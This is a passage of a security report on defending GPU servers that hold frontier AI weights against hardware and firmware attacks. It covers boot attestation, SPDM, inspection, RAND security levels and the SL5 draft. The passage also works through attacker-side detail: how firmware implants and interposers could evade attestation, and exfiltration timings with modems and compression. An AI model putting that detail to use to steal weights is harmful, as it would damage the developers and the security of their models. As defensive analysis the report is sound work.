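| S-NIC attacks | A program on a shared DPU | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | No; the card's programs are outside the host's logs |
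| ReDMArk | A place on the cluster's network | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Unlikely; the operating system doesn't handle the transfers |
| GPUHammer | A program on the same GPU | Runtime Data Manipulation (T1565.003) | No; it looks like ordinary GPU work |
| GPUBreach | A program on the same GPU | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | Perhaps, once the attacker acts as administrator on the host |
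| Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | An open server and control of its operating system | Hardware Additions (T1200) | No; the interposer never announces itself as a device |

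## Firmware protection, attestation and physical inspection

Most of the laboratory attacks on BMCs, network cards and GPUs leave nothing useful in the host's logs. Some defences that don't rely on those logs block altered firmware, and others give a second machine signed evidence of what a component is running. Finding attacks that change no firmware requires physically inspecting the hardware.

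### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot checks each program before it starts and refuses to run one that fails. The system firmware accepts a boot program if it has a signature from an approved certificate authority. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that if an authority can't sign the program, the vendor or the server's owner can store a hash of it instead. A deny list, the DBX, blocks particular certificates and programs. It matters because a signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed program.

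Measured boot blocks nothing. Each stage of start-up calculates a hash of the next stage, sends it to the TPM and then hands over control. The TPM combines the hash with the value it already holds:

new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of next stage)

The symbol ‖ means that one number follows the other. Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. The previous stage records the boot loader's hash before the loader starts, so a malicious loader cannot remove its own hash.

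A TPM records the firmware a server starts with. To detect altered firmware, another machine has to request a signed copy of that record and compare it with the expected values, so MITRE's example, in which the TPM itself detects the change and triggers an alert, is inaccurate. The owner can also tie a drive's encryption key to the expected values, so that the TPM withholds the key if the server starts with different code.

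Secure boot and measured boot complement each other. Secure boot will run an old, flawed boot loader if its signature is valid and nobody has updated the deny list. Measured boot would show that the old version had run.

### What a TPM misses

A TPM records only what the host's start-up code sends it, so it can miss firmware on a network card. The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* distinguishes two kinds of firmware on a card. The main processor runs the card's expansion ROM during start-up, so the system firmware can hash it. The card's own processor runs the rest, which the host normally doesn't load.

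An intruder could replace the code on the card's processor with a version that copies passing data, and leave the expansion ROM unchanged. At the next restart, the system firmware, expansion ROM, boot loader and Linux kernel would all have their usual hashes. The TPM would sign a correct report with the expected values, so attestation would not detect the implant.

BMC firmware has its own flash chip and starts before the host does. According to the NSA and CISA's 2023 guide to BMCs, some controllers send integrity data to a TPM or another security chip, but the presence of a TPM doesn't guarantee that they do (Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*). The guide also lists TPM attestation among the tools ineffective against a compromised BMC.

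Published ATT&CK mappings sometimes miss this distinction. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense credits Secure Boot and Intel's built-in TPM on Windows 11 with protecting against Component Firmware (T1542.002). Its explanation covers UEFI firmware, expansion ROMs, boot loaders and the operating system, but not the code inside a drive or network card. A team relying on the mapping could mark the technique as covered without checking any component firmware.

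### One attestation exchange

A defender needs evidence from a network card to check the card's own firmware. The usual standard for requesting it is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF. DMTF published version 1.4 in May 2025, and SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026)).

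NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes support for the older SPDM 1.1 in ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 cards, and in the NVLink 6 switch chip. These devices include both kinds of network card in the DGX B300. An exchange with one of its ConnectX-8 cards would go as follows.

1. The verifier, a machine that the defender trusts, asks which version and features the card supports. The two sides agree on algorithms. NVIDIA lists SHA-384 for hashes and a 384-bit elliptic curve for signatures.
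2. The card sends its certificates. The verifier checks that they lead back to a root certificate it already trusts, normally the manufacturer's.
3. The verifier sends a challenge with a new random number. The card signs it with its private key, which shows that it holds the key named in the certificate. A recording of yesterday's answer would fail, because yesterday's number was different.
4. The verifier requests measurements, again with a new random number. The card returns hashes of its firmware and settings.
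5. The card signs this exchange too. A program between the card and the verifier cannot change a hash without breaking the signature.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for the firmware release that the owner has approved.
7. If they match, the defender's software admits the server to the cluster. If they don't, it gives the server no work and moves it to an isolated network until someone finds the cause.

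DMTF standardises the messages in steps 1 to 5 but leaves the decision to the defender. NVIDIA supplies the reference values in a file format called CoRIM. According to *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA publishes them through an online service and, for ConnectX cards, alongside the firmware. NVIDIA includes only the measurements that affect a device's security.

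Because these values don't come from the buyer's own baseline, a card that arrived with altered firmware would fail its first check. A card that hasn't been tampered with can also fail, for instance if an administrator has updated its firmware but not the list of approved releases. A hash that matches no release NVIDIA has published would be much more worrying.

#### Who calculates the hash

If the card's running firmware calculated its own hash, an implant could return the expected hash. A root of trust avoids this. The manufacturer builds a small piece of code into the chip, and that code hashes the firmware before starting it.

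Some chips derive the signing key from both the firmware's hash and a secret, so different firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the approved version. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) permits this design but doesn't require it. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes the ConnectX-7 as having this kind of root of trust, called DICE.

A buyer needs to ask for more than "SPDM support", because DMTF requires a device to send only four kinds of response: its version, its capabilities, its choice of algorithms and error messages. The device doesn't have to prove its identity or provide measurements. DMTF also warns against trusting a device in an invasive debug mode, which may let someone read its keys or change its firmware.

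NVIDIA's cards support the challenge and the measurements but, judging by NVIDIA's list of commands, not SPDM's newer notification system. A verifier therefore has to keep requesting measurements to detect a later change.

#### Getting the result past the BMC

A BlueField-3 card has separate roots of trust for its main chip and its BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists both as targets an administrator can check through Redfish. A verifier that checked only the main chip would miss altered firmware in the card's BMC.

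A malicious BMC that relays another chip's signed report can block the report but cannot forge it. If the BMC checks the signature itself and returns only "passed", though, the defender has to trust the BMC. The verifier should therefore fetch the certificates, measurements and signature and check them itself. In a design document for OpenBMC, Sun proposes making SPDM attestation available through Redfish, which would give servers from different manufacturers a common interface.

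### From specifications to products

#### Protect, detect, recover

Attestation can show that firmware has changed, but it doesn't restore the earlier version. NIST's SP 800-193, published in May 2018, advises manufacturers to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that still occur, and restore a sound copy. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) recommends these guidelines mainly to system manufacturers and component suppliers, and says they may also help organisations decide what to buy.

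Recovery also helps against malware such as Cyclops Blink, which tampers with firmware updates. If a separate root of trust holds the recovery code, the infected firmware no longer controls its own replacement.

The 2017 draft names the BMC, the network card and the GPU among the parts that need protection, and warns that an attacker could use a compromised network card to steal data. NIST applies its guidelines to individual devices, so a claim that a server follows SP 800-193 is useful only if the manufacturer lists the parts the claim covers.

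#### Caliptra

Chip companies usually keep the design of a root of trust secret. Caliptra is a root of trust with an open design that they can build into their own processors, GPUs and drives. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as its founders. Caliptra measures the code and configuration that a chip starts with, stores the results and reports them in signed attestations. Version 2 added a wider system for updates and recovery. Version 2.1 added signatures and key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, and a way for a chip's owner to approve the code it runs (CHIPS Alliance).

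Caliptra has had more outside examination than most roots of trust. According to Microsoft, independent companies check mathematically that the circuits have the intended properties, and the project publishes its test results with each release. Microsoft is a founder and so not neutral, but outsiders can inspect the published material. Even so, version 2.1 of the firmware had a vulnerability (OSV, *CVE-2026-11835*), which the developers have fixed.

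It is harder to establish which servers contain Caliptra. In Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, Google said it was adding Caliptra to chips it designs and working with suppliers to include it in theirs, but this was a plan and doesn't show which products on sale contain it. A separate open design, OpenTitan's Earl Grey, is already in mass production, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*.

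#### NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA also runs a service that publishes reference values, which in April 2025 covered GPU drivers, GPU firmware, ConnectX-7 firmware and switch firmware. *NVIDIA Attestation*, an unofficial summary from 2026, also lists a service that checks reports for customers and one that shows whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. A customer who uses all three services relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the expected values and the check itself. A customer who runs the check in-house still relies on NVIDIA for the chip and the expected values.

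The names of attestation measurements can be misleading. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the GPU's attestation still passed after they loaded a modified copy of the driver's kernel module on the host. This is one person's test, but it suggests that a matching "driver" value doesn't show that the host's copy is unaltered. The defender would have to check that copy separately, for example by allowing Linux to load only signed modules.

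The table covers the main defences as of October 2026. Outside testing means work by anyone other than the company or body that produced the defence.

| Defence | Type | In products | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI Secure Boot | Specification | Yes; NSA describes it as normally on by default | NSA says experts routinely examine it |
| SP 800-193 | Guidelines for manufacturers | Varies from part to part | Not confirmed |
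| Caliptra | Open specification and design | Shipment not confirmed | Formal checks by independent companies, according to Microsoft |
| NVIDIA network-card attestation | Product feature based on SPDM 1.1 | ConnectX-7, -8 and -9; BlueField-3 | Not confirmed |
| NVIDIA GPU attestation | Product feature and online services | Data-centre GPUs since the H100 | A user's driver test; the TEE.fail research |

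### Hardening management controllers

Attestation can confirm that a BMC has genuine firmware, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need to change the firmware. American government guidance concentrates on keeping the intruder out. NSA (2023) groups the measures under passwords and settings, updates and integrity monitoring, and network separation. Administrators should:

- replace factory passwords and, where the BMC allows it, give each person an account
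- put BMCs on a separate virtual network, limit which machines can reach them, and limit or block their internet access
- check for BMC updates every month or quarter
- capture and inspect the firmware on a schedule, using security tools that support it
- apply the same protection to BMCs that nobody uses, because someone may connect one later
- move sensitive work to servers that can check both BMC and system firmware

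Network separation is probably the most valuable measure. The AMI login bypass worked however strong the password was, but an attacker needed a route to the BMC to try it over the network. Separation by virtual network depends on correctly configured switches, though, and an intruder with administrator rights on the host may still reach the BMC from inside the server.

The update advice looks slow, because attackers were using the AMI flaw within about three months of its publication. A team that patches quarterly could have installed the fix too late. Many organisations haven't even taken the basic precaution of keeping BMCs off the internet. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that runZero's scans had found 86,000 exposed there.

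### What attestation cannot see

A passive tap on a cable or memory bus changes no firmware, so checking firmware hashes won't reveal it. Encryption is the better defence. PCIe has an optional feature, IDE, that encrypts data between components. Linux Plumbers Conference's *SPDM BoF* (2022) lists IDE among the standards that adopt SPDM. Both components must support IDE, and someone with a tap can still see when data moves and how much.

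Attestation can miss an added circuit because the circuit doesn't have to report its presence. A verifier can collect measurements from all the known devices without detecting another chip on the board. If the chip sits between the BMC and its flash memory, it might supply the genuine firmware during the check and altered code afterwards. A root of trust that copies the firmware into protected memory, checks the copy and runs only that copy would block this substitution, but it would not stop a chip that only monitors the traffic.

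The hardest case is a component whose root of trust was malicious when it left the factory. It has a valid certificate and can return the approved hashes whatever it is running. DMTF acknowledges that SPDM's security depends on identities that are hard to copy or change, but it leaves manufacturers to generate and install the keys. A factory employee who copied a private key could make a counterfeit card that passed every step of the exchange. Open designs such as Caliptra help outsiders find design mistakes, but they don't let a buyer confirm that the chip in a particular server matches the published design.

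Attestation can also pass a server that is being attacked through a flaw in genuine firmware. The unpatched AMI firmware on a BMC would have matched the manufacturer's hash for that version. The verifier's list of approved releases therefore has to exclude versions with serious known flaws, and someone has to keep it up to date.

### Seals, inspection and imaging

Physical measures can address some of these gaps. They begin before the server reaches the buyer.

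#### In transit

The manufacturer can put numbered seals on the case and the crate and photograph them. It should send the numbers and photographs to the buyer separately, since someone who opens the crate can replace both the seal and the packing list. A tracker can show an unexplained stop or detour. Neither seals nor trackers are conclusive, as the NSA's repackaging and the cargo thieves' false GPS signals suggest, but a broken seal or a six-hour stop is a good reason to open that server first.

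#### On arrival

NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34 describes a method NIST built and tested for checking delivered laptops and servers. The manufacturer stores information about the machine's parts inside the machine. The buyer then uses commercial and open-source tools to verify this information and check that the internal components are genuine. This should catch a replacement drive or network card whose identifier differs from the original's, but it would not catch an added chip that exposes no identifier.

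Someone has to open the case to look for a hardware implant. An inspector can compare photographs of the board with those of a trusted one, and use X-rays to look inside connectors and beneath large chips. The trusted board must come through a different supply route, or it could contain the same implant. Manufacturers also change suppliers for minor parts, so an unfamiliar component isn't necessarily malicious, and the buyer needs the manufacturer's records to check whether the change was legitimate. Even a good X-ray is unlikely to reveal a few altered circuits inside an otherwise normal chip.

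Sampling reduces the work, but its value depends heavily on how many servers the attacker altered. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 servers, opens 50 at random, and notices an implant in 80% of the altered servers it opens.

| Altered servers among the 1,000 | Chance of opening at least one | Chance of noticing an implant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 98% |

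Sampling would therefore work well against a factory that altered every tenth board and badly against interdiction of a single server. With ten altered servers, the company would need to open about 260 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If each inspection took two hours, 50 servers would take one technician two and a half weeks, and all 1,000 would take about a year. Opening every server also creates risks, including damaged parts and more people with access to the boards.

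#### After installation

Besides requiring the device certificates that MITRE already recommends, the owner can lock or block unused USB ports and turn off unused network-switch ports. Many server cases have a switch that records when someone removes the lid. The BMC usually keeps this record, so a malicious BMC could erase it. Door records and cameras are better evidence because they don't depend on the server.

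### The same defences as ATT&CK entries

Much of the work of expanding MITRE's supply-chain entry has already been done. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* links the technique to 14 controls in NIST SP 800-53, including provenance, component authenticity, inventory and firmware integrity. It leaves out SR-9, on tamper resistance and detection, and SR-10, on inspecting systems and components, even though both fit the technique closely.

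The table shows how MITRE could write the defences above. Most would fit under mitigations that Enterprise already has.

| Defence | Form in ATT&CK | Technique | Log source | Reason for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Boot Integrity, as now | T1542.001, T1542.003 | Start-up logs, copied to another machine | Secure Boot is off, or the deny list is out of date |
| Measured boot | Analytic | T1542.001, T1542.003 | Verifier's record of TPM reports | Values match no approved release |
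| Device attestation | Boot Integrity, newly linked to T1542.002; analytic | T1542.002, T1195.003 | Verifier's record of SPDM reports | Wrong hash, bad signature or no answer |
| Firmware recovery | New mitigation; analytic | T1542.002, T1495 | Recovery events from the root of trust | A device restores its firmware unexpectedly |
| BMC network separation | Network Segmentation; analytic | T1210, T1542.002 | Traffic records from the management network | An unapproved machine contacts a BMC |
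| Link encryption | Encrypt Sensitive Information | T1200 | Device configuration records | A link starts without encryption |
| Sealed and tracked shipment | New mitigation | T1195.003 | Seal numbers and the carrier's tracking data | Wrong seal or unexplained stop |
| Inspection and imaging | Audit | T1195.003 | Inspection results, filed by serial number | A part differs from the manufacturer's records |
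| Port control | Limit Hardware Installation | T1200 | Network-switch and login records | An unknown device connects |
| Tamper detection | Analytic | T1200 | Case-switch, door and camera records | A case opens without a work order |

The device-attestation analytic could take the same form as MITRE's existing ones. A verifier requests signed measurements from each device after every restart and once an hour after that. It sends an alert if a signature fails or a hash matches no approved release. The defender sets the interval, the approved releases, any maintenance periods and the number of reports to expect. For the network cards in a DGX B300, the defender would expect eight reports from the ConnectX-8s and four from the two BlueField-3s, if each BlueField has its own BMC.

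MITRE's format already allows for this, because a few of its analytics use logs from a machine other than the suspect one. The expected number of reports is the setting a defender could most easily forget. Malicious firmware that cannot produce a valid signature may send no report, and an analytic that looked only for bad reports would treat a server as healthy if it sent eleven good reports out of an expected twelve.

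## What the gaps mean for servers that hold frontier weights

None of the attackers in the confirmed cases stole an AI model's weights, so estimates of how likely such a theft is must rely mainly on expert opinion. ATT&CK offers little help because its hardware and firmware entries barely cover GPU servers.

### RAND's assessment

The most detailed public study of how a model's weights could be stolen is by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It lists 38 methods of theft ("attack vectors") and proposes five security levels for stopping increasingly capable attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the study's conclusion), including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

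RAND's researchers drew on ATT&CK but didn't follow its structure, because they wanted to focus on the theft of weights and avoid extra terminology. They included an attack vector if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said that cases existed but weren't public. MITRE can also admit a technique on private evidence. Unlike MITRE, the researchers also rated how feasible each attack is.

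RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines each kind of attacker by the resources behind a single operation. The table's last column lists some of the hardware measures that first appear at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | New hardware measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Modern devices with a root of trust |
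| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres; a record of every network device; reviews of suppliers' security |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Routine searches for unauthorised devices; security-minded choice of hardware |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Code audits of hardware; no devices near the weights; a hardware limit on output speed |
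| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier; rigorous device inspections |

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. Each score roughly indicates how likely one operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weakest kinds of attacker but higher for at least one of the two strongest.

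The written comments give a better idea of how hard the physical attacks are. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control costs $180, and a capable attacker could anonymously hire a local criminal to get into a poorly protected building. Breaking into a chip designed to resist physical attack is much harder, and RAND thinks probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the expertise to do it.

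The researchers generally put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it addresses, so the levels are a rough guide to how capable an attacker must be. Searches for unauthorised devices begin at level 3, so the experts presumably thought that a criminal group or an insider could plant one. Strict limits on hardware suppliers begin only at level 5. The guide is rough because the researchers also adjusted the levels for other reasons, such as the need for several layers of defence.

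A server altered before delivery is harder to place on this scale because no attack vector is specific to it. One vector, for services and equipment, covers GPUs, printers, electrical wiring and chat software. Another covers deliberate tampering with the AI supply chain, from GPU hardware to training data labels. A buyer can't judge from a single score for either vector how feasible it is to alter a BMC. Component Firmware in ATT&CK is too broad in the same way.

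The examples for services and equipment are also mixed. The clearest hardware case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company and gained access to dozens of countries' secrets over several decades. The closest example to a GPU server is an allegation that Chinese tampering with computer hardware gave access to servers at leading American companies. This allegation resembles Bloomberg's disputed story and shouldn't carry as much weight as the Crypto AG case.

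All of the scores are expert judgements. The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking and most widely on physical access and supply chains, the attacks that matter here. They also agreed less about state attackers than about amateurs and criminals. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest state operations.

RAND cites figures on more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States. Almost 12% of the breaches had a physical element, and over 11% involved an organisation accidentally disclosing its own information. These figures cover every kind of data, and the physical cases may include many lost laptops, so they are of little use for estimating how often anyone tampers with servers.

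### Work since 2024

In 2024, RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. One of its leaders said in the talk *Security* (2025) that the group had about 40 people, and IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* later reported over 50 participants, including chip providers and data centre operators.

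The group published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft proposes keeping weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each inside a single facility. Only approved, signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Companies would inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The draft includes SR-9 and SR-10, the NIST controls on tampering and inspection that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense left out of its mapping for hardware supply-chain compromise.

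The draft's firmware requirements are most detailed for GPUs and other AI accelerators, which must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and be able to prove to another machine what they are running. For start-up checks on other components, Thiergart and colleagues refer companies to existing frameworks such as CNSSI 1253, which the US government uses for national security systems. A company that read only the draft could therefore check its GPUs thoroughly but fail to check the BMC.

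The proposed design would limit the damage from this by sending data to the GPU encrypted. Only the GPU would decrypt it, so a malicious BMC or network card would see only encrypted weights. Current products don't fully support this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation used in the DGX B300, depends on a protected environment on the main processor, and chip companies exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The exclusion matters in practice because the interposer attacks of 2025 were physical attacks.

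The draft came from workshops and consultation, so it also rests on expert judgement, and nobody has yet shown that a company can train a frontier model under its rules. According to the draft, training across several sites may be infeasible, because large data transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives.

Other organisations have begun similar work. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July whose programme lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework for AI data centres. NIST has also drafted its own guidance, SP 800-239. The law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, lists firmware integrity and accelerator vulnerabilities among the threats it covers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also includes attacks on hardware and firmware in its threat model. RAND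 has extended its method to the theft of research ideas, with 44 attack vectors. Most of these lists now include hardware, but that doesn't show how often hardware attacks happen.

Developers' safety policies are commitments rather than estimates of risk. RAND cites Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples. Such policies match security to a model's capabilities, often by naming the attackers the company intends to stop. In 2024 RAND found that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. An outsider can't tell from a promise to stop a criminal group, for instance, whether the company checks BMC firmware or opens new servers to inspect them.

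Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The staff's participation shows that the companies are interested in hardware attacks, but it doesn't show that they have adopted the draft's measures. A developer could use a model's system card, the safety report published with a new model, to clarify whether it has. The developer would need to specify which server components it checks, how it chooses suppliers and which attacks by states it doesn't claim to stop.

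### Three attacks, entry by entry

The table shows how a company would fare in three hypothetical attacks if it kept weights on DGX B300 servers, followed all of MITRE's advice and collected every log that the analytics require.

| | BMC altered before delivery | Network-card firmware altered after installation | Cellular device added in a data hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK entry | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Hardware Additions (T1200) |
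| Mitigation | Boot Integrity | Update Software | Limit Access to Resource Over Network; Limit Hardware Installation |
| Analytic | Unexpected firmware versions, inventory changes and failed boot checks | Kernel records of firmware writes; checksum comparison | New devices in the host's logs; new address leases |
| What the defender sees | Normal versions and a matching baseline | Perhaps one record among a great many | An address lease, or nothing |
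| Control that fills the gap | BMC attestation, inspection and a restricted management network | Attestation before the server receives any weights | Locked network ports, searches and radio shielding |

#### A BMC altered before delivery

Suppose someone opens a server's crate in a warehouse, writes altered firmware to the BMC and reseals the crate. The company installs the server and records its baseline a week later. Boot Integrity and the analytics detect nothing wrong, because the host's start-up code is genuine and the baseline already includes the implant.

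The implant can then wait for months, as the NSA's beacon did in Syria. To obtain the weights, it still has to get from the BMC into the host. The easiest way is through a restart, which is easy to notice.

The best check is to attest the BMC before the server joins the cluster, if the BMC supports attestation. High-security buyers also need to inspect the hardware physically, in case the attacker added a chip instead of changing the BMC's firmware.

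Restricting the management network helps in both cases because it can stop the BMC from contacting the attacker. Most companies would probably benefit more from this than from an X-ray machine, and they can do it without buying new servers.

#### Network-card firmware altered after installation

Suppose this time that an intruder has administrator rights on the host and wants to put an implant in a ConnectX-8 card. They also have a stolen NVIDIA signing key, so the card accepts their firmware.

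The kernel's audit log may record the write among many legitimate commands to the GPUs, but the card then reports the expected version number. Updating the software may not help, because the implant could fake the update, as iLOBleed did.

Attestation can catch this implant despite its valid signature, because its hash doesn't match any release NVIDIA has published. An attack that ran only in the card's memory, without changing its stored firmware, could still pass attestation. To defend against that, the company would need the encrypted path to the GPU that the SL5 draft proposes.

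#### A cellular device in a data hall

A contractor hides a small computer behind a rack and plugs it into a spare port on a network switch. Its cellular modem connects it to the attacker. ATT&CK covers this attack better than the other two cases, and criminals have already attacked banks in much the same way.

MITRE's advice to require a certificate from every device should keep this one off the network if the company enforces it on every port, including management ports. If the device does get onto the network, the analytics may miss it, as they might have missed DarkVishnya's laptops. A more careful attacker might place the device between an approved server and the switch, and share the server's connection after the server has presented its certificate. Encrypting the link between the server and the switch would prevent this.

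Physical searches can also find the device, and RAND recommends frequent ones from level 3 upwards. The SL5 draft bans all wireless equipment from areas with access to the weights and requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is there. It also calls for radio shielding around the area and shielded racks inside it. The racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power, across a range that includes mobile phone frequencies. Effective shielding stops a modem from transmitting the weights even if nobody finds it.

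### How long the transfer would take

Assume that the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the shortest possible transfer time.

| Route | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| BMC's management port | 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours |
| Network card, such as a BlueField-3 | 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds |
| Cellular modem | 50 Mb/s | 3.7 days |

Hourly attestation would usually come too late to stop a 40-second transfer, so the company should check a network card before the server receives any weights. The cellular transfer is slow enough for a search to interrupt, provided the searchers notice the device. If the transfer started at a random time, a weekly search would have about a 53% chance of happening during it, while daily searches would happen at least three times during it.

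The calculation leaves out most of the difficulty of the theft:

- **Reaching the weights.** A BMC normally has no copy of them, and a device on a switch port sees only the traffic that the network sends it.
- **Encryption.** If the weights cross the network encrypted, the attacker also needs the key.
- **Speed inside the server.** A BMC's small processor, or its limited view of the host's memory, may be much slower than its network port.
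- **The route out.** A fast card is useful only if the attacker can get data from the cluster to the outside world at the same speed.
- **Detection.** A network monitor might notice terabytes leaving long before the transfer finished.

Other omitted factors would help the attacker. Ten modems working together would need about nine hours. A thief who controlled the server could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. A copy a quarter of the size would take 22 hours over a single modem. An encryption key would take almost no time to send, since a typical key is only 32 bytes. RAND points out that stealing a key can be more practical than stealing the weights through a slow hidden channel, although the thief must still find a copy of the weights to decrypt.

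A limit on outbound data addresses the problem directly. To make the 2-terabyte transfer take a year, a company would need to limit total outbound traffic to about 0.5 Mb/s, or 5.5 gigabytes a day. That allows about 900 million words of plain text a day, so it could suit a model that only the company's own researchers use. A public service with millions of users might need far more. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them very useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

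Thiergart and colleagues would make the limit a hard cap in hardware, so it works even if nobody notices the theft. The cap has to cover every route out, so if BMC traffic leaves by a separate management network, the company needs a cap there too. A cellular modem bypasses the cap, which is another reason for the shielding.

Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a company should test its isolation regularly.

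### What to pay for first

The main reason to spend early on hardware is the long lead time. A chip company has to design security features into a GPU before manufacturing begins, which can be years before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI companies to set out their requirements while chips are still being designed, and to plan shielded buildings years in advance, so that a company can activate level 5 within six months of deciding it is needed. A company that waited for the first confirmed theft through a BMC might have to keep using its existing servers and buildings for several years.

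Supply chains also change slowly. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments map and then reduce these dependencies. A single company would struggle to do this alone, and can't do it in the month before a delivery.

RAND notes that states build hardware attack tools once and use them repeatedly. This spreads the research cost over many operations, so the cost of attacking one more company could be fairly low. National security experts also told RAND's researchers that most of the strongest state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

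The case for starting elsewhere is that most attackers have easier options, such as stealing a password, bribing an employee, exploiting outdated software or finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The intruders who attacked the password manager LastPass got in through an employee's home computer, using a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, and nearly all agreed on the need for sound basic security, without which more advanced measures work poorly.

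For this reason, RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. An inspected, attested and shielded server is of little use if a researcher has left another copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Elaborate hardware security also takes time from specialists who could be fixing these simpler problems.

Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they appear to. RAND makes an exception to its own advice for a company that must climb several levels within a few years. Such a company should start the slow measures while it is still completing the basic ones. Writing attestation requirements into next year's server contract costs little compared with the servers, and it needn't delay work on passwords.

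Several hardware measures are also quick and cheap. A company can change factory BMC passwords, separate the management network and lock unused switch ports this month. These belong with the basic measures, because they stop ordinary criminals as well as spies. I would put X-ray inspection of every board near the end of the list, unless the company has good reason to expect a state to target its deliveries. Shielding is hard to justify now and hard to add to a finished building, so the best time to decide on it is when the company plans a new site.

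The dispute is partly about which attackers a company expects. A company worried mainly about criminals should spend most of its security budget on protecting accounts and software and guarding against insiders. A company whose model is valuable enough to attract a billion-dollar state operation has to do all of that and protect its hardware too. Nobody has published the data needed to say exactly how such a company should divide its budget.

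### How a coverage score can mislead

A company's ATT&CK coverage score is a poor way to judge its priorities. The hardware and firmware table near the start lists 11 of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in Enterprise, so a company that ignored all 11 could still score 98.4%. Its managers would probably take that as good news, even though exposure to all three attacks above would lower the score by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

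The chart would understate the defenses of a company that invested heavily in hardware security. Attesting every network card would earn the company no more credit than writing one rule for flashing tools. It could also spend millions of dollars on shielding and inspection without changing its score, because MITRE has no analytic for either.

The coverage score is no better at measuring defences against cheaper attacks. Valid Accounts (T1078), the technique for using real logins, counts once, as does the sub-technique for malicious start-up firmware on Cisco equipment. A rule that detects logins from unfamiliar countries would be enough to mark Valid Accounts as covered, but it would miss an employee who copied the weights from their usual desk during working hours.

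Averages are also misleading because a thief needs only one route that works. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. But a coverage score still rises if defenders add ten rules for Windows malware and lose one for network cards.

A company could learn more by rehearsing the three attacks safely. It could load an old but genuine firmware release onto a spare network card and check whether the verifier rejects it, then repeat the test on a server's BMC before the server joins the cluster. It could also leave an unregistered laptop with a cellular modem in a data hall, connected to a spare switch port, and record how many days pass before anyone asks about it.
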